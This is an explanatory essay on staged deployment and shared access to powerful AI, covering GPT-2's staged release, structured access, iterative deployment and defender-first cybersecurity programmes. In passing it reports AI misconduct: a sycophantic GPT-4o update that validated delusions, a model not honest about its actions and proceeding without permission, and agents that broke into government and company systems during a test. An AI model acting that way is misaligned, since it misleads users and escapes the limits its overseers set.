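# Staged deployment and shared access to powerful AI systems

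## What staged deployment and shared access mean

Staged deployment means releasing an AI system in planned steps, each with more users, more capability or more openness. The developer hopes to find faults and misuse while few people depend on the system, and to give everyone else time to build defences before the next step. Shared access means letting many people, organisations or countries use powerful AI, not only its developers or a few customers. Policy writers often propose the two together, but they conflict because most people go without whatever a developer holds back.

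The debate mostly concerns frontier models. The term has no generally agreed definition, but it usually means a general-purpose model about as capable as the best in existence at the time, so the models that qualify change over time. GPT-2, the model at the centre of this section, was at the frontier in 2019 and can now run on an ordinary laptop. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run. Weights are the numbers that training produces and that determine the model's behaviour. Once a developer has published a model's weights, it cannot withdraw the copies other people have downloaded.

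### The dilemma that staging tries to escape

The reasoning behind staging is older than modern AI. In *The social control of technology*, Collingridge (1980) described the dilemma of control, now also called the Collingridge dilemma. Early in a technology's life, people can still change its course easily, but they cannot foresee its social effects. By the time those effects are clear, the economy and daily life have adapted to the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive.

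Collingridge looked for ways to keep a technology controllable rather than relying on better forecasting, as Liebert and Schmidt point out in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* (2010). They also find that the dilemma rests on three assumptions, about time, knowledge and power. The assumption about power matters a good deal for AI, because talk of "controlling" a technology assumes that somebody has the power to control it.

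Staged deployment is an attempt to learn about an AI system in small steps while it is still easy to control. This works only if what people learn from one step holds for the next, larger one. The developer must be able to stop the deployment, and preferably reverse it. It also requires that nobody else release an equivalent system in the meantime, because the schedule would then no longer matter.

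Anticipatory governance, in which institutions prepare for a technology's effects before they arrive, is a broader answer to the same dilemma. The political scientist David Guston developed the idea largely through work on nanotechnology. His approach combines foresight, public engagement and collaboration between social and natural scientists. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, later built a general version for governments, the *Framework for Anticipatory Governance of Emerging Technologies*. The OECD lists the framework's five elements in *Anticipatory governance for responsible innovation in synthetic biology*: guiding values, strategic intelligence (foresight and technology assessment), stakeholder engagement, agile regulation and international co-operation. The OECD's *Steering AI's future* applies the same five to AI.

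Critics doubt that anyone can anticipate well enough for this to help. An essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech centre at Columbia University, defends anticipation but concedes much of their case. Forecasts about technology have a poor record, and its examples include premature warnings that machine-written text alone would destroy democratic institutions. Taking future AI seriously can also make marketing hype more credible. The essay argues that it is enough to ask what hazards and opportunities would follow if plausible extensions of today's systems entered today's institutions, without predicting how everything will turn out.

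The essay gives four conditions under which such work is most needed: progress is fast, the gap between discovery and mass use could be short, the possible outcomes vary widely, and someone can influence which one occurs. It treats the second as the contentious one. New technologies often take years to become working products, which would allow time to wait and see, but a software update can deliver a new model to billions of people. Staged deployment is one of the few ways to deliberately lengthen the gap.

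### What a developer can stage

The simplest way to stage a release is by number of users, such as a thousand, then a million, then anyone. A developer can also stage by type of user. Nolan (2026) reported that in June 2026 Anthropic released a model called Fable 5 to the general public but gave a related model, Mythos 5, only to vetted partners. A developer can also give everyone a weaker version of the system, or one with some capabilities switched off. For example, Google's image-recognition service could recognise only the faces of a particular set of celebrities, and Google limited which customers could use that feature.

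Deployments also vary in openness. They range from the developer running the model on its own servers and users sending it requests, to users downloading the weights. In 2022, Stability AI planned to offer a hosted version of its image generator, Stable Diffusion, before releasing the weights, but the weights leaked 12 days after the hosted release.

A plan for staged deployment or shared access has to settle who gets access and when. A developer can decide these separately, though they are easy to confuse because delaying public access usually means giving someone else access first. It could withhold a model for a year and then release it to everyone at once, or give it immediately to a few hundred hospitals and never to anyone else. The timing depends largely on facts such as how soon rivals will catch up and what defenders can do in the meantime. Choosing the users also raises questions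 of fairness and power, including who picks them, by what criteria, and what happens to those turned down.

### GPT-2, the founding case

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, or weights. OpenAI had trained it on eight million web pages to predict the next word, and it could continue a prompt in coherent prose for a page or more. On familiar subjects it produced a reasonable sample about half the time. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) said that OpenAI would not publish the full model, the training code or the dataset. The company feared that people would use the model to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, and automate spam, phishing and abusive posts. It acknowledged that some researchers could reproduce the work, but hoped to limit how many did so at first and to give the field time for discussion.

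The February announcement contained no timetable, only a promise to discuss the strategy again in six months. The term "staged release" arrived in May, along with a second channel, under which selected partners in AI and security received the larger models early. OpenAI eventually published four sizes over nine months. (It first gave the three smaller ones as 117, 345 and 762 million parameters, and later corrected the figures.)

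| 2019 | Parameters | What OpenAI published alongside |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | A technical paper and code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | Sample outputs from all four sizes, and a first attempt at detecting them |
| August | 774 million | A report on the release, and a standard legal agreement for sharing models |
| November | 1.5 billion | A trained detector of GPT-2 text |

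OpenAI explained in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) that the time between releases allowed it to study risks and benefits as the models grew. The studies produced evidence that nobody had in February. At Cornell University, Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain found that 72 percent of one group of readers judged GPT-2 articles credible, against 83 percent for real New York Times articles, though a person had selected the GPT-2 samples. A later Cornell survey rated credibility out of ten, with scores of 6.07 for the 355-million model, 6.72 for the 774-million model and 6.91 for the largest. OpenAI took the small last increase as a reason to release the largest model. That is a fair argument about persuasiveness, but a weaker answer to the original worry, which was as much about how cheaply fake text could be produced, and in what volume, as about how convincing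 any one article was.

Other results were less comforting. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies trained the model further on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist positions, and showed it could then generate propaganda for each. OpenAI's detector caught about 95 percent of the full model's output, but a few months earlier OpenAI had estimated that a working system would probably need at least 99.9 percent accuracy. Such high accuracy matters because a filter that wrongly flags one human post in twenty would flag 50,000 in every million.

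OpenAI reported no strong evidence of misuse by November. It had seen some discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but no code or actual instances, and it acknowledged that it could not be aware of every threat. The lack of strong evidence is hard to interpret, because one would expect it whether staging had worked or the model had never been very dangerous.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, criticized OpenAI in February for letting a few journalists but no academics use the full model, and for publishing a bullet-point list of dangers instead of a rigorous risk assessment. The EFF also rejected OpenAI's phrase "responsible disclosure", which in computer security means keeping a flaw secret until the vendor has fixed it. Fake text has no vendor who can fix it, and OpenAI had not set a date for disclosure.

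Other critics thought withholding was the wrong tool. Hugh Zhang, in The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019), separated destructive technologies, such as nuclear weapons, from deceptive ones, such as photo editing. Knowing about Photoshop protects people from doctored photographs, while knowing about nuclear fallout doesn't protect them from it. He therefore wanted as much publicity as possible for deceptive technologies, with at most a short delay and a fixed date. A companion piece, The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, took the other side, arguing that fake media had never been so easy to generate and that people had never relied so heavily on social media for the truth.

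The most damaging objection to withholding GPT-2 came from people who rebuilt it. *OpenGPT-2*, by Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, describes how two master's students at Brown University with no background in language modelling reproduced the full-size version with about $50,000 of cloud computing. They published it before the end of August. Cohen argued that withholding GPT-2 slowed work on countermeasures more than it slowed copying, because the best detectors of text generated by such models were models of the same kind.

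Still, the delay did last about six months, because other people chose to co-operate. By the time OpenAI published the 774-million version, it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and none of them had released a full-size model. Two other teams, one at the company Hugging Face and one at the Allen Institute for AI with the University of Washington, had adopted staged release. Chip Huyen, then an engineer at Nvidia, told MIT Technology Review, for *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019), that staging had not been particularly useful for something so easy to replicate, but might be useful as a precedent. That seems about right, and it is roughly what Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, said he wanted. He said the field would need historical examples of handling high-stakes research and had to generate its own.

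Clark was more critical of the episode five years later. In *Import AI 375* (2024), he recalled "very confident claims" about safety and policy. In a passage that Simon Willison reproduced, he warned that people who imagine future risks do not know when those risks will arrive, or how large or severe they will be, and that this is a serious problem when they use the risks to justify present policy. Clark was describing Collingridge's dilemma, having tried to act early himself.

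### From publishing files to structuring access

OpenAI could pause before each step of GPT-2's release but could not undo one, because every step released model weights to the public. Its successor, GPT-3, stayed on OpenAI's servers, and approved users reached it through a web page or an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send requests to the model. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) developed a theory of this arrangement and named it "structured access", meaning that people can use a model as a tool without receiving the files they would need to copy or alter it. This requires both use controls and modification and reproduction controls. Use controls govern who may use the system and for what. For instance, a developer worried about amateur diagnosis can turn away applicants who want a medical adviser. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from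 retraining the model to remove those limits.

Shevlane argues that when a developer publishes only part of a system, there is "no sweet spot" at which a user knows enough for the good uses and too little for the bad ones. His example is DialoGPT, a Microsoft chatbot that sometimes produced offensive replies. The researchers published the model but left out the code that turns its calculations into text. Users couldn't do anything with the model until they found substitute code online, and then they could use it without restriction. A hosted service avoids this problem, and the developer can watch for abuse, close accounts and switch off a capability that turns out to be harmful.

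It also leaves the developer in control of access. Shevlane replied that outside bodies could decide who gets access, or governments could regulate those decisions. Stanford researchers had already suggested a similar arrangement in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), in which a neutral "staged release board" would choose the early users so that auditors could publish unflattering results without fear of losing access.

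Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, ranked the options from least to most open: fully closed, staged release, hosted access, API access, downloadable weights, and fully open, where the training data and code are also public. As a system becomes more open, outsiders can study and audit it more easily, but the developer has less control over misuse. Developers separately choose whether to make access public or gate it, which means limiting it to people they have approved. Gating works poorly for downloadable models because researchers share the files. Solaiman also found that developers, especially large companies, had restricted their language models more often since GPT-2.

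The scheme oddly treats staged release as a single level, even though GPT-2 began there and is downloadable today. Staging makes more sense as movement along the gradient, with gating determining who gets access first.

For some years after 2019 few developers followed GPT-2's example. According to The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos*, the industry preferred to test a model, fit it with safeguards and then ship it, until Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public in 2026. The argument over what developers should do now has five main positions:

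- Developers should release successive models to the public in small steps, a policy OpenAI calls iterative deployment, so that society learns from use.
- Defenders should get dangerous capabilities before anyone else, as they did with Claude Mythos Preview.
- A public authority, and not the developer, should decide whether and when a powerful model goes out.
- Access should spread widely, if necessary through a tiered release of open weights, because concentrated control is itself a danger.
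- Gradual release leaves the main danger in place, since a developer can build and use a dangerous system internally before any outsider has access.

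## The case for releasing in small steps so that society can learn

Much of the published argument for iterative deployment comes from OpenAI, which sells access to the models it releases. This commercial interest is a reason to read the argument carefully, though researchers outside the company have also made parts of it.

The argument starts from the difficulty of predicting how AI will develop and be used. OpenAI observed in its 2023 statement *Planning for AGI and beyond* that most expert predictions about AI had so far been wrong. (OpenAI uses AGI, or artificial general intelligence, to mean AI systems that are generally smarter than humans.) Developers test a model before release, but testers have to guess what people will do with it. A large public will use it in ways no tester thought of, so some failures appear only in real use.

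How bad those failures are depends partly on the size of the step. If a new model is only a little more capable than the last, an unforeseen failure will probably be only a little worse than the ones people have already handled. OpenAI hoped that small steps would minimise situations with only "one shot to get it right" and let people work out what they want from AI while the stakes are fairly low.

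Institutions also have to adjust, and they prepare best for what they have seen. OpenAI expected a gradual transition to give people and policymakers time to experience the benefits and drawbacks of AI, adapt the economy and put regulation in place. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, restated the point three years later in *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), writing that society needs to contend with each successive level of capability and that this takes time because society and technology change together.

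If a developer instead worked in private for several years and then released a far stronger system, users would encounter all its unforeseen failures at once, when the stakes were higher than ever. Regulators, banks and hospitals would have had no practice in dealing with them. On this view, secrecy only delays learning until mistakes do more harm.

### The assumption of steady progress

This argument assumes that today's models resemble tomorrow's closely enough for people to learn about future systems from current ones. OpenAI stated this assumption in *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025). If AI jumped suddenly from solving toy problems to solving world-changing ones, developers could only practice for the jump by treating weak systems with more caution than their power seemed to justify, as OpenAI said it had done with GPT-2. If progress is continuous, developers make the next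 system safe by learning from the current one, and deployment "aids rather than opposes safety".

The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory* reports that Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's head of policy research, disputed this history, arguing that GPT-2's gradual release already reflected the iterative approach. The 2019 record supports his account, since OpenAI released GPT-2 both cautiously and iteratively.

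It is less clear whether progress is still steady enough for small steps. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, called the model a "generational leap" (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). Three days later, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, wrote in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that the next few years would probably bring further jumps at least as large if development continued on its current path.

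Releasing more often makes each step smaller but gives society less time to absorb it. Suppose capability grows at a steady rate *r* and a developer releases a model every *T* months. Each step then has size *rT*, and society has *T* months to absorb it. Halving *T* halves both the step and the time. Only a lower *r* makes the steps smaller without shortening the time between them.

This may help explain why OpenAI's recent statements put more weight on the pace of development. In June 2026, *Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki, 2026) proposed an international organisation that could, among other things, coordinate a slowdown in frontier development so that safety work and society's resilience could keep up. By 30 November, Altman and Brockman wanted AI companies to agree on limits to how smart their systems get, with safeguards required before each step up, according to *OpenAI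 wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026). *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reported that Altman would raise the limits as confidence in the safety measures grows.

This is a change of emphasis from 2023, when OpenAI treated deployment mainly as the way to gain confidence. Under the newer proposal, developers would need to get some of that confidence from evidence about weaker systems before they could take the next step.

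### Iterating on the rules as well

Holden Karnofsky (2024) applied the same reasoning to safety policies in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*. He began by arguing that rules written too early may rest on poor ideas about the risks, but that waiting for mature research could take decades and mean tolerating a lot of danger in the meantime.

Nuclear regulators can quantify risk because they study a limited set of accidents, those that damage a reactor core. Doing the same for AI-assisted weapons is harder. The risk depends on which weapons, which attackers and how much help the AI gives, and the estimate has to cover systems that do not exist yet, with no past incidents to count. Karnofsky argued that by the time good evidence is available, the danger may also be significant.

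He therefore wanted companies to adopt rough policies early and revise them often, as they do with products. His main examples were if-then commitments, in which a company promises certain safeguards if its models reach certain capabilities. OpenAI had marked its version "Beta", and Anthropic had called its own a "current best guess". Karnofsky suggested that critics focus less on these documents' lack of rigour and more on how often companies revise them and whether the companies settle the open questions listed in them. He acknowledged that companies had published few revisions as of December 2024.

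Governments find this harder, because every change to a law means another political fight. Karnofsky suggested, among other things, laws that require outside audits but leave the details to companies, and expert institutes that start with little power and gain more if they earn it. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* similarly urged governments to set consensus safeguards immediately and strengthen them with experience.

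The comparison with products is useful but incomplete. A company can correct a bad policy by editing it, but it cannot edit away the harm from a model that it released under that policy. Revision can also loosen a policy. Karnofsky noted that Anthropic had already changed its commitments to allow more flexibility, which might be sensible learning or might be retreat, and outsiders need the company's reasons to judge. (He disclosed that he is married to Anthropic's president and has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her.)

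### What society can do with the time

The time between releases helps only if people use it to adapt. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) traces harm through five steps: a developer creates a capability, the capability spreads to users, someone uses it dangerously, this causes an initial harm, and that harm has wider effects. Staged release slows the second step. Adaptation means reducing the damage from the later steps, taking as given which capabilities exist and who has them.

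They think this is becoming more necessary because capabilities are getting cheaper. Training GPT-3 in 2020 cost an estimated $4.6 million or more in computing, and two years later the company Mosaic offered the same performance for about a tenth of that.

Bernardi and colleagues divide adaptation into measures that avoid dangerous use, defend against the initial harm, or remedy the consequences. One of their examples is election manipulation with AI-generated text, audio and video.

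| Link in the chain | What happens in an election | Type of measure | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use | Someone fakes a recording of a candidate | Avoid | Criminal penalties; proof that the person opening an account is human |
| Initial harm | Voters believe it | Defend | Public awareness campaigns; records of where a recording came from; detection tools |
| Wider impact | The result departs from what voters wanted, and trust falls | Remedy | Open investigations; in extreme cases, a new election |

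Society chooses among such measures through a cycle of three steps. It identifies and assesses the risks, finds and evaluates possible responses, then puts some of them into practice and measures how well they work. The results inform the next round. Bernardi and colleagues call society's capacity to do this "resilience".

For elections, the first step of the cycle might be for the developer of a new voice generator to look for attempts to imitate politicians while only a few thousand people can use it, and to tell election officials what it finds. Staged release contributes most directly to this step. Officials would then compare possible responses, including how much each would hinder legitimate activity. A criminal law has to leave room for satire, for instance, and a check on new accounts may put off people who need anonymity. In the third step, a platform might start labelling suspected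 fakes and survey voters to find out whether fewer of them believe the fakes.

The survey matters because a measure can backfire. A clumsy awareness campaign might reduce belief in fakes but also lead more people to think that nobody can tell real recordings from fake ones. Politicians could then more easily dismiss genuine evidence as fake, an effect known as the liar's dividend.

The example also shows how slow the cycle can be. A legislature has to pass a law before the campaign starts, and nobody can fully test the measures until an election. Bernardi and colleagues recommend staged release because it gives society more time to adapt, but they point out that society took decades to act against smoking after its dangers were widely understood. They offer their election measures as illustrations and make no claim about how well the measures work.

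### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented test of learning from public use is OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The update made the model markedly sycophantic. It praised users too readily, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*.

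OpenAI published a fuller account a few days later, in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Developers refine a model partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The April update combined several changes, one of which added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that user ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers.

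OpenAI's standard tests looked good before launch, and the small number of users who received the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and decided to go ahead, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. VentureBeat reported in *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) that many users complained, as did AI experts and former executives. Some had seen the model support delusions. By Sunday OpenAI could see something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the effect. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

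Wide use revealed within days what the tests had missed, and OpenAI could reverse the update quickly because the model ran on its own servers. The episode gives less support to the claim that small steps keep failures small. The update changed the model's capabilities so little that OpenAI did not announce it in advance, yet it reached hundreds of millions of people almost at once. Developers also learn little from a limited release if they measure the wrong thing. The A/B test was a small step, but its result was misleading because it measured whether users liked the model, and the fault was that the model pleased them too much.

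OpenAI seemed to learn from the episode. It promised to announce even subtle updates and to block launches over behaviour problems such as deception. Until then it had used its tests for deception mostly to track progress. Willison (2025), who had criticised the company's first explanation as thin, compared the second to a good post-mortem of a service outage.

Seventeen months later OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October 2026. Pearl (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, wrote in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* that the model was not always honest about which actions it had taken and would push ahead with tasks without asking permission. OpenAI had promised that this kind of problem would stop a launch. It is hard to know whether the 2025 episode caused the decision, since dishonesty also matters more in a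 model that operates people's computers for them.

### A failure caught at small scale in 2026

OpenAI handled another problem with far fewer people exposed. During limited, monitored use inside the company, staff saw unwanted behaviour from a long-running model that existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, strengthened the safeguards and then restored limited access (*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, 2026).

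This fits the argument better than the GPT-4o case does, because the first stage was small and someone was watching for the right kind of problem. But only people at OpenAI learned directly, and everyone else depended on the account the company published that July. Society learns from a private stage only as much as the developer discloses, so the strategy has to include reporting. In September, OpenAI disclosed six more safety incidents and introduced a new process for reporting problems internally (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*).

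### People who never agreed to take part

Critics can fairly call iterative deployment an experiment on people who have not consented. Users did not choose the GPT-4o update, for example, and some were relying on ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, a use that OpenAI admitted had not been a primary focus.

Defenders of gradual release can reply that a sudden release would also expose people to unknown risks without asking them, and probably to larger ones. This is a good answer to those who prefer a sudden release, but it doesn't excuse a developer from telling people what it is doing. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI planned to add an opt-in "alpha" stage to some tests, for users who want to give feedback before a launch. That could answer much of the objection as far as users are concerned, if the company uses the stage for risky changes.

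Releasing in small steps does nothing to protect people who aren't users. At a conference in November 2026, Altman discussed incidents in which OpenAI's agents had broken into government systems and those of several companies, including the AI platform Hugging Face. He described the incidents as lessons and defended iterative deployment as the only known way to make the technology safe, according to *奥特曼称AI安全与发展难两全* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Yet, as OpenAI has explained, the Hugging Face intrusion began in an internal test of cyber capabilities, not in a public release. The intrusion shows that contact with the real world is informative, but it is an awkward example of learning through small, deliberate steps, partly because Hugging Face had not agreed to take part.

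### Rivals and release dates

Public releases can also speed up competitors. They show rivals what is possible and let them train their own models on the released model's answers, a technique called distillation. Pachocki wrote that OpenAI hid the written reasoning of its o1-preview model partly to prevent distillation, though its main aim was to keep that reasoning useful for monitoring.

OpenAI anticipated the objection in 2023, when it listed "accelerating an unsafe race" among the reasons it might significantly change its plans for continuous deployment. It did not say how to tell when that point had arrived. Three years later, Pachocki thought no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer, and he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common.

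Landymore reported that on 30 November 2026 Anthropic delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks and said it would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. This shows that a company can slow down on its own, at least briefly. But releasing in small public steps does nothing by itself to stop a race, so people who favor it also need some form of coordination.

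A related worry is that a company's release dates follow its business needs. The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles that double as justification* presents Altman's 2026 principles, which include iterative deployment, as a defence of OpenAI's business decisions. Altman has said that safety, not business pressure, must determine how fast the company moves, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026).

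The record for GPT-6 Astra is mixed. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had "critical" cyber capabilities, and it slowed the model's development and expanded testing (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment and kept its largest planned run on hold. It released Astra on 3 September, less than four weeks after the first warning.

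These delays, and the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra, are evidence that commercial interests do not decide everything. But OpenAI based the timing of the training pause on the work on its own safeguards and monitoring. Hospitals and courts may need years to adjust, and nothing in the company's process measures whether they have. The argument for iterative deployment is that society needs time, but it does not specify how much or who would judge when society has had enough.

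### What a calm record is worth

People may also draw the wrong lesson from a series of harmless releases, since caution can be reasonable even if nothing bad happens afterwards. Altman now describes the early worry about GPT-2 as obviously misplaced in retrospect. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, the blogger thezvi warned against concluding that OpenAI had simply been foolish in 2019 without understanding exactly why the decision was a mistake.

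A series of releases without a disaster can be weak evidence that releases are safe. If each release independently carried a 10 percent chance of disaster, ten releases would still pass without one about 35 percent of the time. This also assumes that the tenth model is no more dangerous than the first, which is unlikely if each model is more capable than the last.

OpenAI has conceded much of this. In 2025 it described lessons from earlier models as "useful but not definitive" for later ones, and Altman expects the behaviour of AI systems to become harder to predict as they advance. Some critics go further and argue that society cannot learn from the last step, to a system that people can no longer control. For earlier steps, near misses are better evidence than the absence of disasters. The testers who found GPT-4o slightly off had noticed a near miss, but OpenAI launched the update anyway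 because the numbers looked good.

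## The case for giving defenders access first

Releasing a model to everyone in small steps also gives each new capability to attackers. This hardly matters for many capabilities, but it matters a lot in computer security, because a model that can find a flaw in a program helps both those who want to fix it and those who want to break in through it. Supporters of differential access, which means giving some users stronger capabilities or earlier access than others, want developers to let defenders use such a model first.

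Supporters are nearly as critical of developers who withhold a model from everyone. A hostile state could still train its own model, steal one, or use an open-weight model slightly behind the frontier, and law-abiding defenders would then have nothing to match it. They call this an "offensive overhang". They also complain that developers usually decide what to block by asking how criminals might use a capability, and seldom ask which defenders could safely have it.

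### Matching access to the model and the user

In the most detailed version of the idea, access depends on how dangerous the model is. If its capabilities are weak, the developer promotes access by opening the model to everyone and encouraging security firms to build on it. If they are stronger, the developer manages access by sorting users into tiers and giving the best-vetted the most freedom. The developer denies access by default only if the model could give a small criminal gang the abilities of a state or make ordinary defences useless. Even then, the developer should find a way for a few defenders to benefit.

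A developer starts by testing the model's cyber skills. The developer could use the scale of the UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, which runs from 0 (no skill) to 6 (the skill of a well-resourced state). A model that scores 2 in one area and 5 in another counts as a 5. Capability is only a stand-in for risk, which also depends on how easily attackers could use the model and how quickly defenders could respond, but capability is much easier to test before release.

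Next the developer sets a goal and looks for users who can help meet it. Thousands of candidates could help reduce flaws in open-source software. A more specific goal, such as reducing flaws in new code before it ships, narrows the search to the people who write the code and the platforms they work on. The developer then compares the candidates by how much depends on them and by how safely and competently they would use the model.

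Makers of operating systems, cloud companies and large security vendors come first because they are both important and well equipped to use the model. Power and water companies are just as important, but many have decades-old equipment and few staff who understand AI, so they need extra support or a supplier who uses the model on their behalf. Independent researchers matter less individually, but they learn fast and can find flaws in open-source software that nobody else is checking. However, they are numerous and hard to oversee, so they would be among the first to lose access if a model became much more dangerous.

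The measures change as a model moves from testing to wide use:

| Stage | Promoting access | Managing access | Denying by default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | Open trials for any security developer | Early access for firms whose products would reach many defenders | Early access only for firms serving the most critical sectors |
| Release | Public service or open weights, with light checks | Tiers based on verified identity, with usage tracking | Background checks, constant monitoring, little or no retraining by users |
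| Product building | Public competitions and shared research | Joint work with vetted firms | Products built in-house or with very few partners |
| Wide adoption | Discounts and public guidance | Computing capacity reserved for verified defenders | The model run as a service for selected defenders |

For the testing stage, developers could agree on a standard period, such as 90 days, in which major software makers search their own systems for flaws before a wider release. Under the most restrictive option in the last row, a developer or government could simulate a state's attack on a willing company and report the weaknesses without letting the company use the model. But the company would have to give the operator access to sensitive systems, and if an intelligence agency were involved, the company might worry that the agency would exploit the flaws itself.

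A powerful model is also the wrong tool for some defenders. Supporters of differential access looked at five attacks or campaigns against critical infrastructure, and badly configured systems were the main or only weakness in all of them. Colonial Pipeline, a US fuel company attacked in 2021, had a remote-access connection without multi-factor authentication, the second proof of identity that most banks now require. A model that finds unknown software flaws would not have helped with that, but a much weaker one that checks settings might have.

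### Project Glasswing

Anthropic tried a strict form of differential access in April 2026. Its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The company decided not to make the model generally available. The launch announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), lists eleven outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic chose the members, though open-source maintainers could apply.

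Members could search their own code and open-source code for flaws, test compiled programs, secure their devices and simulate attacks on their systems. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits, after which members would pay $25 for every million tokens (short pieces of text) they sent to the model and $125 for every million it produced. Anthropic promised to report publicly within 90 days on what it had learned.

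Before releasing the model more widely, Anthropic wanted safeguards that could detect and block the model's most dangerous outputs, and it planned to refine them on a less risky model first. Two months later, Anthropic wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had built safeguards robust enough for general release.

About 150 more organisations from over 15 countries were due to join Anthropic's cybersecurity program, Project Glasswing, in June, once they had met its security requirements. Many worked in power, water, healthcare or communications. Anthropic looked for organisations where a successful attack on their code could be catastrophic, and estimated that for most partners a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, also received access, according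 to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). Anthropic had reason to hurry because it expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months.

Fable 5, the related model that Anthropic released to the public a week later, came with protections that block some high-risk cyber and biology requests and pass them to an older model, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). In August, Anthropic began giving more defenders the results of Mythos 5, the preview's successor, without letting them use the model directly. Anthropic explained in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) that the riskiest behaviour happens when a user can steer the model. Someone using a security product built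 on Mythos might receive a list of suggested patches, but could not ask the model for an attack.

In October Anthropic replaced this patchwork with an expanded, three-tier Cyber Verification Program and said it would move Glasswing's members into the top tier. Every tier includes the latest Mythos models. An independent researcher with a paid account and an identity document could now apply to use a stronger model than the one Anthropic had limited to about 50 organisations six months earlier, though with more safeguards switched on than for a Glasswing member.

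### Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI started with a broader group. *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) describes a pilot, launched that February, in which people who verified their identity would get fewer refusals when they asked for help with security work. OpenAI reasoned that a request to find vulnerabilities in "my code" looks the same whether it comes from the owner or a thief, so it helps to know who is asking. The pilot prohibited members from using the models to steal data, create or deploy malware, or test systems without permission. A separate invitation-only programme offered more permissive models to selected researchers and teams.

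A week after Anthropic announced Glasswing, OpenAI said it was expanding its own programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. It argued in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) that it was neither practical nor appropriate to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", and that clear criteria and increasingly automatic checks should determine who gets access. Members included US Bank and the security firms SpecterOps and Zscaler. OpenAI also let US and UK government testers evaluate GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of its main model trained to refuse less.

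OpenAI's condition for wider release differs from Anthropic's. In April, OpenAI judged its safeguards good enough to release its ordinary models broadly, and it expected them to be good enough for the next few models too. It restricts access to models it has made more permissive, but it does not cap the number of members and aims to admit as many legitimate defenders as it can verify.

In August OpenAI divided the programme, now called Daybreak, into Blue and Red tiers. Blue removes the external filters that screen requests, while Red adds models trained specifically for security work. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (OpenAI, 2026) reports a test on a set of advanced requests, including ones for developing attacks. The company's main model at the time, GPT-5.6 Sol, completed 1.5 percent of them for ordinary users and 2.0 percent for Blue members. GPT-5.6-Cyber, available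 only to Red members, completed 95 percent. Admission to Blue therefore makes almost no difference for the most dangerous work, and preventing misuse there depends almost entirely on how well OpenAI vets applicants for Red.

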